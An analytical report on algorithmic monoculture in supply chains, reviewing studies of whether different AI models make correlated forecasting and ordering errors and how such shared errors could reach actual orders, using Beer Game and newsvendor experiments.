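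The ensemble reply partly applies to supply chains. Suppose the fifty grocers in the earlier example all forecast the same thing, such as growth in national tomato sales, with independent errors of about 100 pallets each. If they all switch to the average of their forecasts, each grocer's typical error falls to about 14.1 pallets. But all fifty now make the same error, so the typical error in their total is about 707 pallets, the same as before. The total error is unchanged whatever the correlation, because fifty times the average error equals the sum of the individual errors. Each grocer's plan improves, but the supplier faces the same swings in total orders. If the grocers instead use an ensemble to choose a cannery, and it ranks canneries the same way for everyone, all fifty will choose the same one.

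Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to choosing suppliers, but only when capacity is tight. If cannery A had room for both grocers, both could use it, and the more accurate ranking would be better. The result doesn't cover how much to order, for which the variance formula is the right tool. The hiring models also measure average value, and a second-best hire is usually only slightly worse for a firm. Supply chains can absorb errors with almost no loss until spare capacity runs out, and then losses rise steeply. An average loss of 1% or 4% is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a bad week.

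Models of algorithmic monoculture compare firms that share an algorithm with firms that make fully independent judgements. Grocers' judgements were never fully independent, so these models overstate what firms would lose by adopting a common AI model.

The argument about exploration may transfer best. Hiring forces firms to try lower-ranked candidates because each favourite can take only one job. But a good cannery can add a shift or a production line and keep most of the orders. If every grocer's model ranks canneries with long records higher, newer ones get few orders and build no record, so when the favourite fails, the grocers know little about the alternatives. That would weaken the substitutes that premise 4 depends on.

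### The corn blight of 1970

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, and the standard warning is the American corn crop of 1970. Seed companies used a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which made corn plants male-sterile and saved the cost of removing the tassels by hand. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn carried it. A new strain of a familiar fungus then proved especially damaging to those plants. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15% of the crop and US$1 billion, while *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) gives about 16%.

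The closest parallel with AI is that farmers were growing different corn hybrids that shared one component. That spring, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker noted that the hybrids came from many inbred lines and varied genetically. Firms that buy different planning products built on the same foundation model are in a similar position.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case. Training again can produce models that fail on different cases if the failures come from random choices made during training. But if the dataset has no example of the case, all the models may fail together, and only more data will help. All planning models trained on records that include no closure of a major port would be in the second situation.

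The analogy is weaker in other ways. The fungus spread from plant to plant, so farmers in some regions had warning, whereas a faulty update can reach every user at once. Farmers can also draw on more diversity than AI buyers can. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) notes that South America has hundreds of potato varieties and argues that two operating systems are little better than one. By that standard, four model developers would not be many. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that the comparison with software is misleading, because a single system with automatic variation can be a sensible defence against attackers. But that argument is about malware, and a forecasting error does not come from an attacker who has to adapt to each copy.

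The epidemic lasted only one year, partly because alternatives existed. According to NDSU's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a university teaching page, seed companies turned to other stocks that resisted the fungus but yielded less and needed detasselling by hand. Farmers had to wait until the next planting to use them. A grocer that has kept its old forecasting program and the people who can run it could switch back within days, but one that has kept neither may need longer than a growing season.

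## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Premise 2 is that the models behind firms' plans err in the same direction at the same time. This is close to certain if fifty grocers all give similar data to one model, but less obvious if they are split between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Using models from different companies (vendor diversity) does not guarantee that the models' errors are unrelated (error diversity), and a cannery that supplies the grocers benefits only from error diversity.

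### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers AI models gave on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

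HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so if two models both answered wrongly and chose at random, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate. In the study's HELM regression, an average pair from different companies gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 62% for an average pair from the same company. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure for different companies rises to about 74%. On Hugging Face, having the same developer or base architecture made more difference than accuracy did. Goel and colleagues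 (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for each model's overall accuracy. This weakens the case against premise 2, since firms that can afford the best models will tend to buy them.

But a third is too low a baseline. It would be right only if every wrong option were equally tempting, and people who write exam questions try to make some wrong options look right. In a test of 15 models described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was especially attractive. Law students might well have chosen that option too.

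### How much agreement to expect

Whether models agree too much depends on how much they would agree if they were independent. Statisticians call an assumption about that baseline a null model, and the choice of null model can change the conclusion.

Suppose two AI models forecast a grocer's tomato sales, and a forecast counts as wrong if it misses by more than 10%. Half of all weeks have a promotion. Each model is wrong in 50% of promotion weeks and 10% of ordinary weeks, which averages to 30% over a year. If their errors were independent over the whole year, both would be wrong in 30% × 30% = 9% of weeks. But their errors are independent only within each type of week, so both are wrong in 25% of promotion weeks and 1% of ordinary weeks, or 13% of all weeks. The extra joint failures arise because promotions are hard for both models to forecast.

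Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data with a null model that accounts for question difficulty. The null model comes from item response theory, which is used in exam design. It gives each AI model an ability score and each question two scores, one for difficulty and one for how sharply the question separates strong AI models from weak ones. It fits these scores to all the answers, then uses them to predict how likely each AI model is to get each question right. Two AI models show excess agreement only if they agree more often than those predictions imply. Jo and colleagues scored every answer option separately, so the null model could also account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

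Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply on both leaderboards. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they agreed a little less than difficulty and ability would predict.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that monoculture is a myth, because the method has no outside measure of difficulty. It estimates how hard each question is from the answers of the models being tested. If every model gets the Easter weeks wrong because of a shared blind spot, the method will classify those weeks as hard and will not flag the models' agreement. The blind spot could be detected only if the test included a model that got those weeks right.

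When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among them appeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. The same thing happened with forty very similar programs for predicting people's incomes. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when all the models being compared are alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

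The paper leaves the HELM result open because developers may have built all of HELM's models in similar ways. It concludes that some monoculture exists among Hugging Face's models. These fall into two clusters, which seem to reflect who built the models rather than which subjects they are good at.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. Some excess agreement remained after this adjustment, averaging 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the calculation uses each model's overall error rate, as in the 9% figure above, so part of this excess may still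 come from the same questions being hard for both models.

A study from outside academia offers weaker support for Jo and colleagues. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), published on the website Future Shock, covered 395 models and 27,842 questions. The typical pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.498, but the typical correlation was −0.018 after adjusting for difficulty. Only 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare, and the method again estimated difficulty from the models themselves. In a cleaner follow-up with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained.

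Zinner also grouped models by which questions they failed, and the groups had almost no relation to which companies made the models. That conflicts with the clusters on Hugging Face, possibly because many models there are adapted from the same few open ones. Either way, the number of vendors seems to be a poor measure of how many independent models there are.

### From quiz answers to forecasts

A planning model usually estimates a quantity or the probability of an event rather than choosing from a list of options, so tests of forecasting and estimation are a better guide to premise 2 than multiple-choice quizzes are.

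Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, built a simulated market in which small AI agents bet on the answers to quiz questions about common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Some agents were told to bet against the truth. The others all ran the same model, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70. In a separate test of four model families, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. This suggests that switching to another family would reduce the correlation but leave much of it in place. The quiz probably inflates both figures, because models learn misconceptions from the same text.

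In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

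The correlation of 0.77 is less alarming than it looks, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If one forecaster always said 40% and another always said 60%, without reading the questions, their errors would correlate perfectly, because only the outcomes would vary. Spiro reports that the Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084. If nobody could do much better than that, and each model's forecast were the best possible one plus an independent mistake, then by a rough estimate the models' errors would still correlate at about 0.5. Only correlation above that level would suggest shared mistakes. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research, so the comparison may not be fair.

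Better evidence for premise 2 is that all three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Planning models with the same bias might overestimate the chance of strikes, storms and price rises, which would lead every grocer using them to overstock.

Newer models still resemble each other. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. The researchers also searched for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. These similarities are between forecasts rather than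 errors, but a model can add as much to a team as Grok 4 did only if some of its errors differ from the others'.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that AI models don't all make the same mistakes. It sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of them, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, when combined, matched or beat the strongest. That would be impossible if all the models made identical errors. Each comparison had about seventy possible pairs, so a few of these results may be luck.

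The study that comes closest to testing order quantities is Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. It collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, such as "how many piano tuners work in Chicago?" Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Errors were no more similar between models from the same family than between other models. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. If planning models did this with sales, they would all order too much of slow-selling goods and too little of fast-selling ones. But these were fairly small models answering from memory, whereas a grocer's model has years of sales records.

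| Study | Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Two-option quiz | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Kohli | Judging pairs of sentences | not tested | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Spiro | Probabilities of real events | not tested | 0.77 |

None of these correlations adjusts for difficulty. The quiz and sentence figures also come from right-or-wrong scores, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula for orders.

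### Why models might share errors

The most obvious reason different models make the same mistakes is that developers train them on much of the same public internet, so they pick up the same facts, gaps and habits. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), for example, four models agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 questions, and the paper judged four of those cases to be real shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy in kilojoules per mole when the expected answer was in kilojoules per gram. The equivalent mistake in a supply chain would be for models that had learned the same convention to all read an order for 100 cases as 100 pallets.

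Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data by training small models to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance from US census records. In one arm of the experiment, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each model learned from different people in the same population. The models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, but accuracy was nearly identical in the two arms, so a firm that checked only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

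Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. On tasks with photographs of celebrities, models built on the same foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch on those photographs alone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the small dataset. Among these models, those adapted least were the most alike. The experiments used small models from 2022 and earlier, on tasks far from planning. Even so, the results suggest that fifty grocers who each retrain a shared model on their own sales would differ more than fifty who use it as delivered.

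Later stages of training may add to the problem. Developers usually adjust a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared one model before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. This result is for copies of one model and doesn't show that different companies' models become more alike, though they might if the companies trained for similar preferences.

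A developer may also build on another company's model, or buy training data from the same firm as its rivals, without telling its customers. Kim and colleagues found two models on HELM, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no published link between the two, but a grocer that chose these models for diversity would have gained almost no diversity by using both.

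Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. The new model could plausibly inherit the old one's mistakes along with its skills, even if the two models' developers share no other data. None of the studies above separates the effect of distillation from that of shared training text.

More accurate models have more similar errors, perhaps partly because improvements tend to fix errors that other models don't share. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an analysis of commercial AI systems from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. When one system became more accurate, most of the cases it newly got right were ones the other systems already handled correctly. The cases that all of them failed stayed unsolved and made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

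Some of the errors that models share may come from people. Spiro found that, across five topics, human forecasts from before ChatGPT appeared tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87). This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics. If the finding is right, the models learned part of their bias from human writing, and replacing human planners with AI would add less correlation than the raw figures suggest.

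### Hard for every model, or hard for everyone

The dispute over null models matters less to a cannery than to a statistician. In the promotion example, both forecasts were wrong in 13% of weeks, and the cannery has to cope with those weeks whether the cause is that the models are alike or that the weeks were hard to forecast. The variance formula also uses the raw correlation, without subtracting the part due to hard questions.

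In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two runs of the same model correlate at 0.91 when measured against the true answer. They are almost unrelated when measured against the model's average error on each question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Both measurements are correct, but the first is the one that matters for stock, because the true answer is what customers actually buy.

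Errors attributed to difficult items can also come from a fault in the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* attributes the largest component of shared error among ten AI judges, 29% of the total, mainly to difficulty, because it tracks how many judges got each item wrong. A blind spot common to all ten judges would have produced the same pattern.

If a week is hard for every model to plan for, a grocer gains nothing by switching vendors. Whether AI is to blame for the resulting mistakes depends on whether the planners it replaced would have done better.

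| What goes wrong | Does AI add correlation? | Would another vendor's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A late frost that nobody could foresee | No | No |
| Every AI model misjudges an early Easter, but experienced buyers don't | Yes | No |
| One vendor's update makes its model ignore public holidays | Yes | Yes |

The Easter row is the worrying one, and some evidence suggests such cases exist. The Stanford HAI article reports a test with 656 photographs of skin conditions, in which three AI models failed together on darker skin more often than their individual error rates would predict. The two dermatologists who reviewed the same photographs showed no such racial pattern. In Spiro's study, the Metaculus community's average squared error was about half that of the models, so people foresaw many outcomes that the models did not. But the community is a crowd of keen forecasters, whereas most grocers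 have one or two buyers. AI forecasting has also improved considerably since GPT-4o.

If the correlations for numerical estimates applied to orders, vendor diversity would help only a little. With fifty grocers, going from one shared model (correlation 0.91) to fifty different ones (0.59) would make the swings in total orders about a fifth smaller. The actual benefit could be larger or smaller, because these tests put the same question to every model, whereas grocers ask about different shops, so much of the error will be specific to each grocer. The test results should apply best to forecasts of national demand, the price of tinplate or the length of a port strike, because grocers ask nearly the same question about these.

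Correlations measured in calm conditions may also understate how often models would fail together in a crisis. When Zinner gave models instructions that conflicted severely with the task, they failed together 4.3 times as often. That was a stress test, and nobody knows how often firms' data or instructions would confuse models in a similar way.

### Demand forecasts

No published study appears to have measured how closely the errors of different foundation models correlate on demand forecasts. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for premise 2, and research on other kinds of forecasts only partly fills it.

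Some foundation models learn from series of numbers instead of text, which suits them to sales records. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) tested two of them on measurements from intensive-care patients, and their errors correlated at 0.91. The errors of a rule that repeats the last reading also correlated with those of the other methods, at 0.77 to 0.90. Most of the correlation therefore seems to come from sudden changes in patients that no method predicted. If sales behave the same way, AI models' errors would normally be highly correlated, and so would those of the methods they replace.

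Different methods can still produce quite different errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of American COVID-19 cases from 2020 to 2022. The models formed a few clusters, with correlations often above 0.95 within a cluster and weak or negative correlations between clusters. For retail sales, *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) found that combining several types of model made forecasts more accurate, which implies that their errors differed, but the paper doesn't report a correlation.

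Chance variation in training might also make firms' forecasts differ a little. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) trained the same deep-learning models repeatedly on the same data. For at least a tenth of the series, forecasts varied by 10% or more between runs, and in some cases by nearly 20%. Chronos, a ready-made foundation model, had no such randomness. Two grocers with the same sales history would therefore get the same forecast from Chronos, but somewhat different forecasts if each trained its own model.

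Without measurements of how correlated different AI systems are, researchers have to assume a value. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models Moroccan cereal farms that use AI advice on how much fertiliser to apply. In the model, the harm from shared errors depends heavily on this correlation. Belgaid could not estimate it from the available data and had to try a range of values.

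Measuring whether models make the same mistakes in forecasting demand would not be especially hard. M5, a public set of Walmart sales records, is a standard test for forecasting models. Researchers could run several vendors' models on it and publish the correlations between their errors, alongside the same figures for older forecasting methods. Belgaid points out that one batch of test data can't separate lasting shared errors from coincidences, so the test would have to cover several seasons and regions. The test would also need forecasts that human planners made for the same products and weeks, which M5 does not contain. Planning-software vendors may have such records, because their systems often log both the software's suggested order and the buyer's changes to it.

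## Whether a shared model error ends up in actual orders

Premise 3 is that errors in a model's answers reach actual orders. A wrong forecast doesn't harm a cannery if a buyer overrules it or other software corrects it before the order goes out. No firm appears to have published how often that happens. The evidence comes from simulations, many of them versions of a classroom exercise called the Beer Game.

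### The Beer Game

Four players run a beer supply chain. The retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Each week they decide only how many cases to order or, for the factory, how many to brew. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to each other. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This one small change usually sets off a strong bullwhip effect, partly because players overlook beer that is already on its way and order it again.

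Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents and compared their costs with those of twelve teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in total. In the best set-up, the agents used a small Qwen model from Alibaba, saw current customer demand and had a spending limit. (The version of Qwen differs between the paper's text and its tables.) These agents' costs averaged 652 over a 20-week game, 80% below the human average of 3,207.

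That comparison overstates the AI agents' advantage because a few bad teams raise the human average, even though the researchers excluded one team with costs of 208,920. The median team's costs were 1,735. The best AI set-up beat that by 62% and beat the best human team by about 6%. GPT-5 mini with no spending limit or extra information averaged 2,142, which is a third below the human average, but seven of the eleven teams did better.

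### Identical games, different orders

Long and colleagues also ran each model through the same 25-week game thirty times, with the same customers and instructions. Costs varied widely. In the table, variation means the standard deviation of costs as a share of the average.

| Set-up | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
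| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues use "agent bullwhip" for the growth of differences between repeated runs of the same game, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect happens within one game. In a given week, the retailer's order was nearly the same in every run, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a great deal, and the differences grew over time. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have been the cause.

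A simplified model in the paper shows how small differences grow. Each firm updates its forecast by giving a weight of λ (lambda) to the latest order it received and 1 − λ to its previous forecast, and it aims to hold or have on order enough stock for θ (theta) weeks. If one firm's orders contain some randomness, the variance this causes grows at each stage further up by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

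With λ = 0.1 and θ = 3, Γ is about 1.69. Random differences in the retailer's orders pass through three more firms, so at the factory their variance is at least 4.9 times (1.69³) as large and their typical size at least 2.2 times.

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and neither reduced the variation between runs. They conclude that the model follows a poor ordering policy, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, and that repeating the question only reproduces it. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would produce thirty identical games. More likely, the most frequent answer occasionally differs between runs, and the poor policy then magnifies the difference.

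### Random variation and shared bias

Randomness of this kind is a problem for the firm that uses the agent, but it matters much less to a supplier with many customers. Two grocers that ask the same model the same question get separate random draws, so the randomness is part of each firm's private error and averages out across customers. Averaging does not remove a bias in the model, because all the firms that use the model share it.

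Suppose each of the fifty grocers in the earlier example has an ordering error made up of a shared part, with a standard deviation of 60 pallets, and a random part of its own, with a standard deviation of 80. Each grocer's total error then has a standard deviation of 100 pallets, and ρ is 0.36. If better training cuts the random part to 20 pallets, each grocer's typical error falls by more than a third, to 63 pallets. But ρ rises to 0.9, and the standard deviation of total orders barely changes, from 3,053 pallets to 3,003. The grocers would still overwhelm their suppliers about one week in five.

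The drop in variation from 26% to 13% after further training therefore provides little evidence about premise 3. The 40% fall in average cost is more relevant, because it probably means that training also corrected some of the model's consistent mistakes.

The harm from a shared bias also depends on whether the bias changes over time. If a model always orders 5% too much, the cannery will learn to expect it, but a bias that appears only in unusual weeks is harder to prepare for. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias that might behave like this. The study ran the Beer Game with DeepSeek and GPT models, including GPT-5, and estimated how strongly the agents' orders responded to stock on the shelf and to goods already on order. In every set-up, the agents gave too little weight to goods on order, which is also the classic human mistake. This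 may do little damage in calm weeks, but if a port strike delayed everyone's deliveries, fifty agents with this bias would all reorder goods that were already at sea.

### Ordering habits that models share

The simplest test of an ordering habit is the newsvendor problem. A seller orders once, before knowing demand, and throws away whatever is left. The best order is the quantity that will cover demand with probability (price − cost)/price. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300 and the price is 12. If each unit costs 3, the probability is 75% and the best order is 225. If each unit costs 9, the probability is 25% and the best order is 75. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150 in both cases. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same problem to three models:

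| Who orders | Average order when the best is 225 | Average order when the best is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |
| People (an earlier experiment) | 177 | 134 |

All three models erred in the same direction in both cases. For the high-margin product, though, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well as people, so replacing human buyers with either would add almost no shared error. For the low-margin product, all three models over-ordered by more than people did, and GPT-4's excess was 70% larger than people's. The pattern also depends on demand, since GPT-4o's orders were close to optimal when demand was skewed, with occasional very high sales.

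Results for other models are mixed. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured the pull towards average demand in five models, on a scale where 0 means the best order and 1 means ordering the average. GPT-4o scored between 0.9 and 1, Qwen-2.5 about 0.7 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly 1.4, so its orders went past the average, away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull. Yet all five models produced a bullwhip effect in the Beer Game, and Gemini's was the worst, so doing well at one ordering task doesn't guarantee doing well at another.

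Some biases pointed in opposite directions. When delivery times were uncertain, Qwen-2.5 held nearly seven periods' worth of stock and ran out in 26% of periods, while DeepSeek-V3 held less than two periods' worth and ran out in 54%. If a cannery supplied users of both models, some of their errors would cancel. The two studies also had different results on whether models chase recent demand, meaning that they order more after a busy week and less after a quiet one. Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested did this more than people do, while Zhao and colleagues found that theirs did it less. This matters because fifty grocers that all chased demand after the same sunny week would over-order together.

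*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used eleven models as simulated managers in nine well-known experiments. In the newsvendor experiment, nine of the eleven models both under-ordered the high-margin product and over-ordered the low-margin one. Human orders were spread over a wide range, but even four of the strongest models kept giving the same few quantities. This makes AI buyers look much more correlated than human ones. The difference may not matter much for total orders, because the scatter in human orders would mostly average out across fifty grocers and leave the same bias. It should matter more when firms choose a supplier or carrier, because varied choices spread the load across more suppliers and carriers.

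Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have weaker biases. Jiang and colleagues report that the strongest DeepSeek and GPT models they tested converged on a similar, near-optimal strategy. If that trend continues, shared ordering errors will get smaller, but models from different companies will also behave more alike.

### Between the answer and the order

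In these experiments, the model's answer is usually the order. A real firm has several steps between the answer and the order, and each can affect a shared error differently.

**The firm's own data and prompts.** The system in *InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024) shows what an agent typically reads before it orders: its stock, unfilled orders, recent sales, deliveries on the way, a description of expected demand and a few lines of written strategy. A grocer's own figures make its order different from its rivals' orders, but they don't correct a bias that the model applies to everyone's figures. Written instructions sometimes reduce that bias. When Zhao and colleagues prompted Qwen-2.5 to reflect before answering, its pull towards the average fell from 0.7 to about 0.25. But Liu and colleagues found that biases persisted even when the prompt included the formula for the best order.

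Prompts can also be a shared component, if a software vendor gives all its customers the same template. Long and colleagues tested a more specific wording of the agents' objective. It cut costs by 44% with GPT-4o mini but raised them by 22% with GPT-5 mini and by 70% with a Qwen model. A vendor that made such a change after testing it on only one model could worsen the orders of every customer that used a different one.

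**Fine-tuning.** The further training in the Beer Game had the model play many simulated games and reinforced the orders that led to lower costs than in the other games. It succeeded when one model learned from all four firms' experience. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone gave worse results than no training. Most real firms also have only their own costs to train on. A grocer, for example, does not see its cannery's costs. A planning-software vendor might see enough firms' costs to do better, but it would probably sell the same trained model to all of them, and they would share whatever errors remained.

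**A conventional optimiser.** If the model supplies only a forecast and an ordinary program calculates the order, the program will count the goods already on their way and apply the right formula, which removes the ordering habits described above. But it will not correct a wrong forecast, and it can magnify the error. Suppose a grocer sells 100 cases a week, deliveries take four weeks, and the program keeps five weeks' forecast demand in stock or on order. If the forecast rises to 110 by mistake, the target rises from 500 cases to 550 and that week's order rises from 100 to 150, so a 10% forecast error causes a 50% ordering error. At that rate, if all fifty grocers' forecasts were 1% too high in the same week, the extra orders would use up the suppliers' 5% margin. Programs that smooth their orders would reduce the jump.

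Agents can also use such programs as tools. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) found that tools improved results considerably in some situations, while letting neighbouring firms' agents talk to each other worked better in others.

**Spending limits.** The limit in the Beer Game stopped agents from spending more than twice the total customer demand. It cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, with no retraining. But the researchers knew total demand in advance, which no grocer does, and they acknowledge that a limit can be too loose to help or too tight to allow for a real surge. A spending limit also can't prevent orders that are too small, such as when a model fails to account for a public holiday and every grocer using it orders too little.

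**Human approval.** Liu and colleagues recommend human oversight, but none of these studies tests whether a person who must approve an order catches the model's mistakes. The newsvendor results give a reason to doubt it, because a buyer who would have ordered 177 units is unlikely to object when GPT-4o suggests 176, although the best order is 225. Buyers should be better at catching errors that look odd to them, such as an order of the usual size in the week before Easter.

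The software that carries out orders can also add its own errors. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer, with the manufacturer's AI agent ordering for the whole chain. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer ran out, and the chain often met less than 5% of customer demand. The cause was a flaw in the program's replenishment rules, which had no step for sending stock on to the retailer, although Dhar presents the hoarding as a paradox of collaboration between AI agents. The chain without AI met only about 11% of demand, so the comparison is not informative either. The study is better evidence about planning software than about AI judgement. If a vendor sold software with such a flaw to fifty firms, all fifty would have the same problem, whichever models they used.

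| Step | Wrong forecast that all users share | Poor ordering habit |
|---|---|---|
| Own data and prompts | Passes it on, unless the firm's data contradict it | Sometimes reduces it |
| Fine-tuning | Helps if the training data cover the situation | Reduces it if training covers the whole chain |
| Conventional optimiser | Passes it on and may magnify it | Removes it |
| Spending limit | Stops only extreme over-ordering | Stops only extreme over-ordering |
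| Human approval | Untested; may catch errors that look odd | Untested; may miss habits that people share |

Premise 3 is therefore most likely to hold for forecasts that are wrong but plausible, because none of these steps reliably stops them. It is less likely to hold for absurd orders, or for bad ordering habits at firms that use an optimiser to calculate order quantities.

### An experiment with competing firms

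All the experiments above simulate a single buyer or a single chain. In the Beer Game, one model often runs all four firms, but these firms trade with each other rather than compete. The results therefore show how an error grows on its way up a chain, but not how closely the orders of fifty rival grocers would move together.

Competition can also spread a shortage to firms that don't buy from the supplier where it began, which can't happen in a single chain. In an example from *Supply Chain Networks* (2026), one supplier can fill only half of its orders, so a customer orders more from a second supplier. Orders to the second supplier rise from 20 units to 30, but it can deliver only 22.5. Another of its customers, which never dealt with the first supplier, receives 7.5 units instead of 10.

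A suitable experiment would have fifty grocers' agents order from a few canneries with limited capacity. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) offers a way to generate the demand. Each retailer sees only its own sales, but all sales depend partly on a common state of the market that no retailer observes. The experimenters would know this state, so they could distinguish whether orders rose together because of demand or by mistake. Each agent's error would be the gap between its order and the order that a good rule would produce given the state.

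Running each demand history thirty times would separate bias from randomness. A grocer's error for a given week, averaged over the thirty runs, would be mostly bias, and the correlation of these averages between grocers would show how much of the bias they share. A simulated year would take 78,000 orders, which is feasible for AI agents. The experimenters would then compare grocers that all use one model, grocers that use several models, and grocers that use an older planning program. *ShortageSim* (2025) comes closest to this design. In its simulations of up to ten competing drug manufacturers, average supply fell as the number of manufacturers rose. A study of shared errors would need to keep the number of firms fixed and vary how many use the same model.

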